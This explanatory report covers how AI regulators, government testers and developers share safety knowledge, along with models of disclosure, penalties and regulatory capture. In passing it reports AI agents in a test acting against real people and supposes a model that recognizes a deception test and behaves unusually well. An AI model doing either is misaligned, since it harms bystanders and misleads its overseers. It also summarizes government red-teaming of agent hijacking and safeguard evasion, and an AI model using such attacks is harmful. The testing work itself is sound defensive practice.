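# Can AI Regulators and the Developers They Regulate Learn from Each Other's Safety Practices?

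## What regulators and AI developers know, and what it means to learn from each other

Governments and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) each know things about its safety that the other doesn't. The companies know how they trained their models and where those models have failed. Governments know about weapons and hostile states, and they can compel companies to answer questions. Much recent AI policy, from testing agreements to incident-reporting laws, is meant to transfer this knowledge from one side to the other.

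In one such exchange, in July 2025, a team at a small US government testing center found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the agent's computer and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company had already helped the team learn the system's architecture by giving it early access to the product.

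### What each side knows

A developer is a company that trains or builds AI systems and is subject to rules on them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers know things about frontier models that they must share before outsiders can test the models properly. For example, in May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, versions of the models without certain guardrails, the company's internal guidance on biological misuse, and the step-by-step reasoning of the models that monitor for it. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

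Outsiders don't see any of this, or the results of internal tests, the ways a company's own staff use a model before release, or the failures that engineers noticed and quietly fixed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, described "systemic opacity" in the industry, with gaps in information about training data, safety practices, pre-release testing and effects after release.

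Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows things relevant to a decision that the other cannot observe. It explains only part of what regulators don't know. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers keep much of their information proprietary for commercial reasons, and they cannot always predict how their own systems will behave. A disclosure rule can help regulators get information that developers withhold, but not information that developers themselves lack.

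Governments' knowledge is harder to list because much of it is secret. The clearest example concerns nuclear weapons. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year probing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure setting. It then gave the company a list, at a classification level that allowed sharing, of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically.

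Checking the classifier was awkward because the NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic, which in turn could not share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA examples, and the agency confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. In that test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. On real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic's figures are preliminary, but neither side could have built the tool alone.

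Governments can also compare several companies. The UK AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can notice when two competitors share a weakness. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for this work: to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers protect their systems. Developers can also learn from each other directly. Since March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, have had a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities.

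Regulators also have experience and, in some cases, extensive legal powers over companies. Governments have long supervised dangerous products, and some of their agencies run their own tests, as the US road safety agency does when it crashes cars with dummies inside. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) describes national authorities that can obtain a high-risk system's technical documents and even its code, order corrections, take the system off the market and impose fines.

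### Cooperation, persuasion and capture

A regulator that depends on companies for its facts may end up serving them. This is usually called regulatory capture, but definitions differ. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, which covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, a company that talks a regulator out of a useless rule has captured it. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, gives a narrower and more useful definition, in which regulation turns away from the public interest and toward the interests of specific groups. Under this definition, influence counts as capture only if the public loses by it.

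The repair of ChatGPT Agent was ordinary cooperation, in which the two sides shared confidential material without bending any rules. Persuasion is harder to tell from capture. Suppose a developer shows a regulator that a proposed safety test would miss the behavior it is meant to catch, and the regulator checks the data and rewrites the test. The rule now matches the developer's wishes, and the public is better off. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Daniel Carpenter's argument that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself prove capture. It is more useful to ask whether the regulator could verify what the company told it and whether it heard from anyone else.

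Capture can happen without anyone lying. Tran and colleagues also describe what Wagner calls "information capture", in which well-resourced participants submit so much technical material that the volume gives them an advantage. AI combines fast innovation, information asymmetry and concentrated resources, all of which make capture more likely.

People also carry knowledge between regulators and developers when they change jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) advises California on carrying out SB 53, its frontier AI law. Three of the report's writers and advisers have since moved, one to the state office that receives incident reports under that law, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. People who make such moves bring their expertise and may also bring their loyalties, though the job changes alone don't show whether they do.

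### Who can punish and who can only test

A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, set requirements or punish. A government evaluator tests AI models but cannot itself punish. The US evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when it found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

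| Body | Type | Role | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Regulator | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act | Documents and access to models; the Commission can fine |
| National market surveillance authorities in the EU | Regulator | Check high-risk AI systems on the market | Documents, code, corrections, withdrawal, fines |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Regulator | Receives incident reports under SB 53 | Reports; the state's Attorney General can seek penalties |
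| Sector agencies, such as the US road safety agency | Regulator | Apply the rules of one industry to products that contain AI | Varies by industry |
| UK AISI | Government evaluator | Tests models and safeguards | Nothing; access is voluntary |
| CAISSI | Government evaluator | Tests models, drafts guidance | Nothing; agreements are voluntary |

The difference matters because a developer may tell a tester things it would keep from an enforcer. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* makes a similar argument, that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or helping competitors. The Forum's members are the developers that would pay those penalties, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The access OpenAI gave UK AISI fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since developers may also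 give evaluators access because the evaluators are good at finding flaws.

To gain this confidence, an evaluator depends on others' consent. In October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration dropped its request that American developers not share unreleased models with UK AISI. That request, though it came from a third party, had been enough to put the institute's early access at risk.

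CAISSI is weaker still. Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government and to lead unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026) put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said it had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had not published its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, although officials had finalized it in August. An evaluator that doesn't publish its findings can still help a developer fix a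 flaw, but other developers and the public can't learn from that work.

### Four channels

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke the limits on its behavior, though each law defines it more narrowly. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. A self-report is a developer's own account to a regulator of something that went wrong. A safe harbor is a legal promise to limit or rule out the use of information reported in good faith to punish the reporter. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting, which goes one way from company to authority after a defined event, from information sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions. It would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, which would spare regulators many trivial reports but let developers decide which warnings the government receives.

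*Government testing.* Evaluators attack a model or its safeguards, before or after release, and tell the developer what they found. This is most productive when it is repeated, with the developer strengthening a safeguard and the evaluator attacking it again. Evaluators also learn about their own practice. After AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people, UK AISI restricted internet access and added live monitoring, and it published these changes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

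In a regulatory sandbox, a developer tests a product with a regulator's guidance before or while it enters the market. The developer learns what the rules require of that product, and the regulator sees how it works while the product is still easy to change.

*Shared standards.* Laws tend to state broad requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. Companies can contribute their knowledge to these standards, but Lewis and colleagues warn that large multinationals supply most of the participants because few others can afford teams of experts for such slow work. In the United States, the standards are voluntary. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a CAISI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from AI.

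Developers also write rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which risks they test for and what they do when they find them. SB 53 builds on these frameworks by having developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which government bodies then check. Third-party auditors, outside bodies that check developers' safety claims, can do some of this checking. Leading US developers agreed in December 2026 to hire such auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

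### Three tests of learning

All four channels can be in heavy use without anyone becoming safer. Three tests help to distinguish learning from activity. The first is transfer, or whether knowledge reached the recipient. The second is change of practice, or whether the recipient acted differently because of it. The third is outcome, or whether safety improved.

Sending a report to a regulator passes only the test of transfer, and barely passes it if nobody reads the report. A meeting also passes only that test. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, the industry explained to officials how it distinguishes sharing, reporting and response. The slides, available as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), show only that the industry presented its view. Even a regulator's written reply can be misleading evidence of learning. Tran and colleagues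 summarize a study by Love of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will hold up in court.

Some changes of practice also fix more than others. OpenAI's one-day repair blocked one way of attacking one product. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack by government testers that evaded the company's detection, after which the company restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness. The broader change is more useful because it should also stop attacks that nobody has tried yet.

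Outcomes are the hardest to establish. How much safer ChatGPT Agent's users became when its vulnerabilities were fixed depends on whether a criminal would have found the same ones and how many others remain. UK AISI's work on biological safeguards comes closer to a measured result. OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger after the work. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker. This is evidence that misuse became harder, but not that anyone prevented an actual case, and the public learns of it from OpenAI, whose own product was being tested.

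No single kind of evidence covers all three tests. Researchers can use theory to work out when a company would gain by keeping quiet, but not how often real companies are in that position. Experiments can isolate a single cause, such as who pays an auditor, but usually in settings far from AI. Aviation and nuclear power have safety records long enough to compare accidents before and after a reform, though aircraft change much more slowly than AI models. Car and medical regulators have dealt with AI products in actual use, but most of these products are narrower than a frontier model.

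Legal texts establish what companies must share, not whether they do. Accounts of government testing describe real repairs to frontier models, but the testers and developers wrote those accounts themselves, and neither has much reason to publicize a collaboration that achieved nothing. The incidents of 2026 show how reporting worked under real pressure, but only in the cases that came to light. Studies of lobbying and public comments can trace who supplied which arguments to officials, though they can rarely establish what those officials would have decided without them.

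## Theories of disclosure, penalties and capture

Suppose engineers at a developer find a dangerous flaw in one of its AI models, and nobody outside the company knows. A simple economic model can show when the company would gain by telling the regulator. It compares only costs and leaves out conscience, which surely matters in real companies.

### When a developer reports and when it looks

Let R be everything that reporting costs the company, including staff time, bad publicity, closer supervision and any penalty for companies that come forward. Let B be the value of what comes back, such as lessons from other companies' failures or certainty about what the law requires. If the company stays silent, there is a chance q that someone else discovers the problem, and then the company pays a sanction S. Silence costs qS on average and reporting costs R − B, so the company reports if

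R < qS + B

If, for illustration, S is 100, q is 0.2 and B is zero, the company reports whenever doing so costs less than 20. A regulator can encourage reports by raising the sanction, inspecting more often, reducing the cost of reporting or sending back something useful. A regulator that sends nothing useful back relies entirely on companies' fear of discovery.

This assumes that the company already knows about the flaw. Usually it must first decide whether to look for one. Let c be the cost of a search and h the chance that a problem exists, and assume that a search always finds a problem that is there. A company that looks, and reports what it finds, expects to pay c + h(R − B). A company that doesn't look expects to pay hqS, because outsiders may still discover the flaw. It therefore looks only if

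R < qS + B − c/h

With c at 2 and h at 0.5, the company looks for a flaw only if reporting costs less than 16, but it reports a flaw it already knows about if reporting costs less than 20. Suppose reporting costs 18. The company would report a known flaw but would rather not look for one, because looking costs 2 + 0.5 × 18 = 11 on average and not looking costs 0.5 × 20 = 10. If the regulator sends back lessons worth 5, the net cost of reporting falls to 13, so looking costs 2 + 0.5 × 13 = 8.5 on average and the company looks.

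The two thresholds differ by c/h, the average amount a company spends on searching for each problem it finds. This amount grows quickly as problems become rarer. If only one search in twenty finds anything, c/h is 40, and with B at zero the company wouldn't search even if reporting were free. This scheme therefore gives companies the least reason to search for the rare and severe failures that worry governments most, unless the sanctions for them are much larger.

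This result depends on several assumptions, some of which are plainly false. The most important is that finding a flaw has no value to the company except as something to report. But developers test their models largely because flaws hurt their own products. If finding the flaw also saved the company 4 in lost business, then at R = 18 looking would cost 9 on average, and the company would look. The model therefore underestimates a company's incentive to look for flaws that annoy paying customers, and is more accurate for flaws that harm third parties. However, a company that looks for its own reasons may fix what it finds and tell nobody, especially if the repair makes later discovery unlikely. That makes its users safer, but the regulator and other developers don't learn about the flaw.

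The model also holds q, the chance of discovery, constant, although internal tests leave emails and records that investigators can find later. Suppose q rises to 0.3 once the company has written the flaw down. The company then reports known flaws at any cost below 30. Its threshold for looking stays at 16, because a company that never looks creates no records. A law that punishes knowing concealment more harshly than ignorance likewise improves the reporting of known problems without giving companies more reason to look for them.

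Finally, the model treats the company as a single decision-maker, though safety staff may want to report while lawyers want to wait. It also assumes the company cares only about average outcomes, but a cautious company might pay more than 20 to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing 100.

### Penalties that discourage checks

So far R has been a fixed number, but it usually includes the penalty for the violation reported. If a company that reports itself pays the same 100 as one that gets caught, no company will report itself, because staying silent carries an expected penalty of only 20. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in *Optimal Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that the regulator should charge a company that reports itself slightly less than the penalty it could expect from staying silent, here a little under 20. This doesn't weaken deterrence, because a company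 thinking of breaking the rule still expects to pay about 20 whether or not it reports. The regulator also saves the expense of tracking down the companies that report themselves.

Higher fines can therefore make reporting less attractive. Suppose a company pays 30% of the full fine if it reports and has a 20% chance of being caught if it doesn't. With a fine of 100, reporting costs 30 and silence costs 20 on average. With a fine of 200, reporting costs 60 and silence 40, so staying quiet saves the company 20 instead of 10. Raising fines encourages reporting only if the share charged to companies that report is smaller than the chance of catching those that don't.

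Kaplow and Shavell assume that wrongdoers know what they have done. A developer often doesn't, and then a charge of just under 20 is too high. At 19, the company in the example would report a known flaw but wouldn't look for one. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) raised the general problem, and Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) developed it into a comparison of legal regimes. Under strict liability, a company pays for its employees' wrongdoing however careful it was, so it has a reason to monitor them insofar as monitoring prevents wrongdoing. But monitoring also uncovers wrongdoing that happens anyway, which increases the penalties the company can expect. If that increase is large enough, the company stops monitoring.

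Arlen and Kraakman separate measures that prevent wrongdoing from measures that expose it. In AI, a filter that blocks dangerous requests prevents wrongdoing, and a search of old logs for misuse that the filter missed exposes it. Strict liability works well for prevention because the company knows which precautions are cheap and effective, and the regulator can leave the choice to the company by setting the penalty to match the harm. For monitoring, investigating and reporting, Arlen and Kraakman prefer a legal duty, with lower penalties for companies that fulfil it.

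Their preferred system combines the two. Penalties start high and fall for companies that monitor, investigate and report, but even the most diligent company pays an amount equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. For a harm of 10 and a one-in-five chance of detection, the penalty would be 50. Without this remaining penalty, careful companies would expand risky activities because they wouldn't bear the full cost.

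A duty to look can change the outcome in the running example. If the sanction rises from 100 to 120 for a company that never tested for the flaw, not looking costs 0.5 × 0.2 × 120 = 12, against 11 for looking, so the company looks. But the regulator has to judge whether the company's tests were any good, and the company knows much more about that than the regulator does. Arlen and Kraakman concede that combined regimes are more expensive to run. They also thought that the American versions of their time gave companies the wrong incentives to monitor and report. Those versions were the federal sentencing guidelines for companies and the audit privileges that at least 18 states had enacted by the end of 1996.

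Their analysis mainly concerns employees who break the law on purpose, though they argue that its basic structure extends to accidents. An employee may behave better for fear of being reported to the police, but an AI model has no salary or liberty to lose, so this part of the analysis applies less well to AI. The argument about a company's reluctance to investigate itself applies better, because it doesn't depend on the wrongdoer fearing punishment.

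They also give a reason to be careful about B. If a government pays companies for reporting wrongdoing, a company could encourage the wrongdoing, profit from it and then collect the reward. This kind of abuse is harder when the reward is lessons and legal certainty instead of cash.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a safe harbor as reduced penalties or immunity for organizations that find violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. This fits the theory well, because to qualify a company must look for violations as well as report them. Protection for reporting alone, like the limited immunity that US aviation offers pilots, makes more sense when the person reporting almost certainly knows what happened. Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting systems to work better when they offer such protections,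 or when they cover risks that reporters themselves want reduced.

Researchers have not settled whether weak penalties are worse than none. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) discusses an earlier model, with one AI provider and one business customer, in which weak safety regulation backfires. The effect disappears in the paper's newer model, which includes competition among customers and bargaining over price. Because the result depends on how the market is modeled, policymakers shouldn't put much weight on it.

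### What silence reveals

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that under some conditions a regulator can infer from a developer's silence that its results are bad. If ten developers have all run the same safety test and can prove their scores at no cost, the one with the best score publishes it. The regulator then assumes that each of the others has the average of the remaining scores, so the second-best developer, which is above that average, publishes too. The same reasoning applies to each developer in turn until only the worst has stayed silent, and everyone will know that its score is the lowest. Economists call this unravelling.

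A regulator can't reliably infer bad results from a developer's silence if it doesn't know who ran the test. Suppose that half of 100 developers have a certain flaw. If all of them test for it and the 50 without it prove that they are clean, the regulator can infer that the other 50 have it. But if only 20 test, about 10 can prove that they are clean. Of the 90 silent developers, 50 have the flaw, so silence raises the regulator's estimate from 50% to only about 56%. The regulator can't tell which silent developers found the flaw and which never tested. This is another argument for requiring every developer to run a test, because the regulator could then infer bad results from silence.

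Unravelling also requires that developers can credibly prove their results without losing much. A developer with good results may keep them private if the evidence would reveal trade secrets, and a regulator that can't check a result has little reason to believe it. Incident counts are also hard to interpret. A company that reports no incidents may have had none or may have poor monitoring, and a company that reports many may be monitoring more closely.

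Developers have even less reason to report failures to each other. Most of the benefit of a report goes to the companies that read it, while the drawbacks fall on the company that wrote it, so each company would rather read others' reports than write its own. An agreement to share can survive if members notice who never contributes and exclude them. This is hard to enforce for near misses, because a company can easily withhold one that nobody else saw.

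A warning can also help a rival by revealing how far ahead its author is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this with two laboratories. The first knows whether its research is at an advanced stage and may have found verifiable evidence that its model has a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, outsiders take precautions, such as patching software. The second laboratory sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research.

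In Ding's numerical example, a laboratory that finds a danger can publish a warning, and a rival decides whether to speed up. Speeding up gains the rival 10 if the first laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way, the rival loses 3, plus another 3 in added risk once it knows the danger is real, so it speeds up only if it thinks the first laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced. Of the laboratories that find such a danger, 70% are advanced, so the rival would always speed up if all of them had to publish. But publication is voluntary, and when the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses 1. Advanced laboratories therefore withhold warnings more often, which makes a warning weaker evidence that a laboratory is advanced, and the rival speeds up only some of the time.

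Ding then adds a reward for publishing warnings, in the same units as the other payoffs:

| Reward for warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | −0.0202 |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| 3.25 | 60.6% | −0.0244 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.0767 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8.3% | −0.1593 |

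With no reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident in this model, because the laboratory would itself suffer in an accident and so warns only when the benefit of the precautions outweighs the danger from a faster rival. A small reward prompts useful warnings that the laboratory would otherwise have withheld. When the reward is above 4.2, the extra racing does more harm than the warnings do good. Over much of this range, the rival's estimate of the chance that the laboratory is advanced stays at exactly 60% while the racing gets worse, so an official who counted the warnings and checked their quality might not notice the harm.

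The confidential channel increases the reduction in accident risk more than sixfold, even though its reports reach fewer defenders than a public warning. It lets advanced laboratories warn defenders without alerting the rival. This supports giving developers a private way to report, provided the channel doesn't leak.

All of this assumes that advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up. If their lead were too large to catch, news of it would discourage the rival, and the incentives would reverse. The changes in risk are also tiny and come from invented parameters, so only their direction is of interest. The game also has no regulator. If an agency that could punish the laboratory ran the confidential channel, the laboratory would again have to consider the sanction when deciding whether to disclose.

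Ding opens with a real case, Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. However, OpenAI said it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. So developers do react to news of each other's progress, though those rumors were not a safety warning.

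### What a knowledge gap is worth

The chance of discovery, q, depends on how hard the regulator looks, and regulators have interests too. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) simulates government regulators and AI companies that repeatedly shift towards strategies with higher payoffs. The regulators drift towards inaction as oversight becomes more expensive, but regulate more when neglect would damage their reputation. This suggests that q will be lowest for systems that are expensive to inspect, probably including frontier models, though the simulation is not evidence about actual officials because its payoffs build in both responses.

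George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) takes a harsher view of regulators' interests. Governments can ban, compel, tax and subsidize, and Stigler argued that an industry may want to acquire these powers. It might want a subsidy, for example, or a licensing rule that keeps out new competitors. Politicians can supply such rules in exchange for votes and money. Small groups have an advantage in this trade. A rule worth $100 million to one company may cost each of 50 million people $2, so only the company has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist.

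Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though it later became the standard reference for the idea. He went further than most people who use the phrase today, arguing that industries acquire regulation from the start and that it is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. On that view, a developer that asks for AI regulation deserves suspicion. But information plays little role in his theory, so it can't show whether a better-informed regulator would be harder to capture.

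Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, made information central. Their model has a legislature, an agency and a regulated company. The company knows whether its costs are high or low. The agency sometimes obtains proof of the true costs and sometimes learns nothing, and it can hide proof but not forge it. The legislature sees only what the agency passes on. A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how capture pays:

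1. The government needs a company to carry out a safety evaluation. The work costs the company either 40 or 100, and only the company knows which.
2. Without proof, the government has to offer 100 to be sure that the work gets done. A company with costs of 40 keeps the difference of 60. Economists call this an information rent.
3. The agency finds proof that the cost is 40. If it passes the proof on, the payment falls to 40 and the company loses its 60. The company would therefore give up anything less than 60 to have the agency bury the proof.
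4. Favors such as a future job are usually worth less to the official than they cost the company. If half the value disappears on the way, the official can gain at most 30. The government can keep the official honest by offering a reward of more than 30 for the proof.

If the gap is wider, with a low cost of 20, the company's hidden gain rises to 80, the official can gain up to 40, and the government must pay more to keep the official honest. The more a company knows that its overseers don't, the more it gains from a compliant regulator.

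The government can also reduce the profit that the company could offer to share with the official. Suppose it pays half of the fixed price of 100 plus half of the company's actual costs, which it checks afterwards. The company with costs of 40 receives 70 and keeps 30, half of what it kept before, so it has half as much to offer the official. But it also has less reason to keep its costs down, since the government pays half of any waste. In the full model too, the threat of capture pushes governments towards contracts that reward efficiency less.

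Laffont and Tirole wrote about companies whose costs the government pays, and most AI regulation doesn't work like that. The nearest equivalent to the hidden 60 is the money a developer saves when a regulator believes that a test is too expensive to require or that a safeguard can't work. Whether an official could discover that such a belief is wrong depends on the access the law provides and the official's technical skill.

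The working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making* concludes that an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping the legislature uninformed, because the agency can help it by withholding information, so regulation does not simply go to the highest bidder. A captured agency may make no false statement for others to find and simply withhold a test result. An agency that publishes its findings by default is harder to capture in this way, though publication may bring back the racing problem in Ding's model.

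Another approach shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to companies, which must show that they comply. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people with private information have no reason to misuse it. In this framework, compliant and non-compliant providers sometimes look too similar to tell apart, and even a well-designed rule that keeps out the non-compliant ones also keeps out some compliant ones.

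### A third party with the same information

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Tripartism* (1991) that the same conditions encourage both cooperation and capture. When the same officials deal with a company for years and have some discretion, the company can admit mistakes and expect fair treatment, but it can also get to know the officials well enough to offer them favors. Limiting discretion, rotating staff and having one agency oversee several industries are the usual defenses against capture, and each makes cooperation harder. Rotation has a further drawback for AI, because an official who has just learned how a developer tests its models would have to move on.

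Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping the close relationship between regulator and company and letting a public interest group watch it. The group would see the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations with the company, and could take the company to court if the regulator wouldn't. They conclude that some forms of capture are desirable, though those forms wouldn't count as capture under the narrower definition.

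The numbers from the previous example show why a third party could help. The company gains 60 if the proof stays hidden, and the official would lose a reward of 20 by hiding it. Since the official receives only half the value of any favor, buying the official's silence costs the company 40, which is less than it gains. If a public interest group also has the proof and would need to receive 20 to keep quiet, the company would have to spend 80 to gain 60, so it would not buy their silence.

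However, the group may depend on the company for money, or its staff may hope to work there. If it would settle for 5, its silence costs the company 10, the total is 50, and capture is profitable again. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting other groups compete for the role, so that a group that has grown too friendly with the company can lose its place to a rival. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they still don't take seriously enough the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. An honest group could also fail to represent the public, for example by blocking a useful product to please its donors. This argument depends heavily on who pays the outside checker, and researchers have tested the effect of this in experiments with auditors.

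AI also makes equal access harder to grant. A public interest group can read a factory's emissions records without endangering anyone, but it can't so easily be given a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model, or the classified information a government used to test for such advice. The group might have to employ people with security clearances, and few of them are likely to be independent of both government and industry.

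Journalists and commentators could do some of the monitoring of developers and regulators without any formal role. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) builds on an earlier game in which developers built safe systems only if users based their trust on how effective the regulators were. The earlier game didn't explain how users would learn this, so the new one adds commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models take the roles of users, developers and regulators in a similar game, with and without public information about the regulators' reputation. Both games assume that users can refuse an AI system they don't trust, which is a weak assumption for people whose employer chose the system and for bystanders it might harm.

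### Rules for problems nobody understands yet

The theories so far assume that the company knows something and the regulator has to get the company to disclose it. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2018) considers industries in which neither side knows what needs doing. Modern products combine parts from many firms, and together these firms can create hazards that none of them intended or noticed. Nobody can put a probability on such a hazard in advance. The reporting model needs those probabilities, so it can't be applied until someone has at least recognized the type of problem.

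Their main example is Norway's offshore oil and gas industry. Under this approach, a rule is a best guess that can be revised. Companies set out how they will control the risks they know about and report the failures and near misses that their plans didn't prevent. The regulator compares reports from different companies, looks for causes that no single company could have recognized, and revises the requirements for everyone. The companies then follow the new requirements until those turn out to have flaws too.

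A similar cycle for AI might start with a required test for deceptive behavior. One developer reports that its model recognized the test and behaved unusually well. The regulator asks other developers whether they have seen the same thing, warns them, and replaces the test. Under a fixed rule, the regulator might have kept using the flawed test to certify models for years. In terms of the three tests of learning, the developer's report transfers knowledge, the new requirement changes practice, and later failures give some indication of whether safety improved.

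The approach is attractive for a technology whose makers can't always predict what it will do. It requires a regulator with enough expertise to compare failures and enough contact with companies to hear about them. That contact carries the risks that worried Ayres and Braithwaite. A company that helps rewrite a rule after each failure has many chances to weaken it, and the regulator may have no independent way to tell a rule that didn't work from one that was merely expensive to follow.

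Reports are also harder to get than in the earlier examples, because the most valuable ones describe failures that broke no existing rule. The developer faces no sanction if an outsider discovers such a failure, so S is zero and the condition for reporting shrinks to R < B. This means the developer reports only if what it gets back is worth more than the trouble of reporting. A law can restore the sanction by punishing the failure to report, but its drafters then have to describe the failures that count before anyone knows which ones matter.

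## Experiments with auditors, inspectors and near misses

Controlled experiments can test parts of these theories by changing a penalty or a payment and comparing what people do. Some useful ones involved students in a computer lab, factories in India and staff at NASA. None involved an AI developer or regulator, so applying each result to AI requires a separate argument.

### Self-reporting in the laboratory

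*An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005) tested the reporting decision that Kaplow and Shavell had analyzed. In the experiment, 180 students played for real money. Each student chose how likely an accident would be, from 5% to 95%, and earned less for safer choices. The student then faced a 60% chance of inspection and paid $2.50 if it uncovered an accident. Hiding an accident therefore cost $1.50 on average.

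Every student played this basic version first and then six versions that allowed self-reporting, in varying order. In three, students learned for free whether they had had an accident, and in the other three they had to pay 20 cents to find out. The fine for a reported accident also varied. In theory, a student who cared only about average earnings would be indifferent between reporting an accident and not reporting it at a fine of $1.50 if finding out was free, and at a fine of $0.97 if finding out cost 20 cents.

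| Fine for a reported accident | Cost of finding out | Students who chose to report | Accidents | Accidents that stayed hidden | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-reporting | – | – | 92 | 37 | 108 |
| $2.35 | Free | 38 | 83 | 25 | 96 |
| $1.50 | Free | 79 | 91 | 19 | 82 |
| $0.97 | Free | 117 | 112 | 13 | 61 |
| $1.50 | $0.20 | 66 | 86 | 19 | 86 |
| $0.97 | $0.20 | 94 | 99 | 16 | 73 |
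| $0.60 | $0.20 | 134 | 119 | 9 | 51 |

Murphy and Stranlund estimated the numbers of accidents and inspections from the students' choices. Hidden accidents are those that led to no fine. When the fine was $1.50 and information was free, the results matched Kaplow and Shavell's argument well. Students had about as many accidents as before, but half as many stayed hidden, and the authority needed about a quarter fewer inspections.

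Charging 20 cents for the information made reporting less common. At a fine of $1.50, the number of students who chose to report fell from 79 to 66, and at $0.97 it fell from 117 to 94. The reporting inequality predicts this gap between reporting a known problem and looking for an unknown one. The authority could restore reporting by lowering the fine, but students then took less care. At the lowest fine, they had about 30% more accidents than with no self-reporting.

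The value of that trade depends on what the authority does with the reports, which the experiment left out. A reported accident led only to a fine. Nobody repaired anything or warned the other players, though repairs and warnings are the main reasons to want reports from AI developers. A regulator might accept somewhat less care in return if one developer's report led five others to fix the same flaw, but if nobody read the reports, the lower fine would only reduce what developers pay for accidents.

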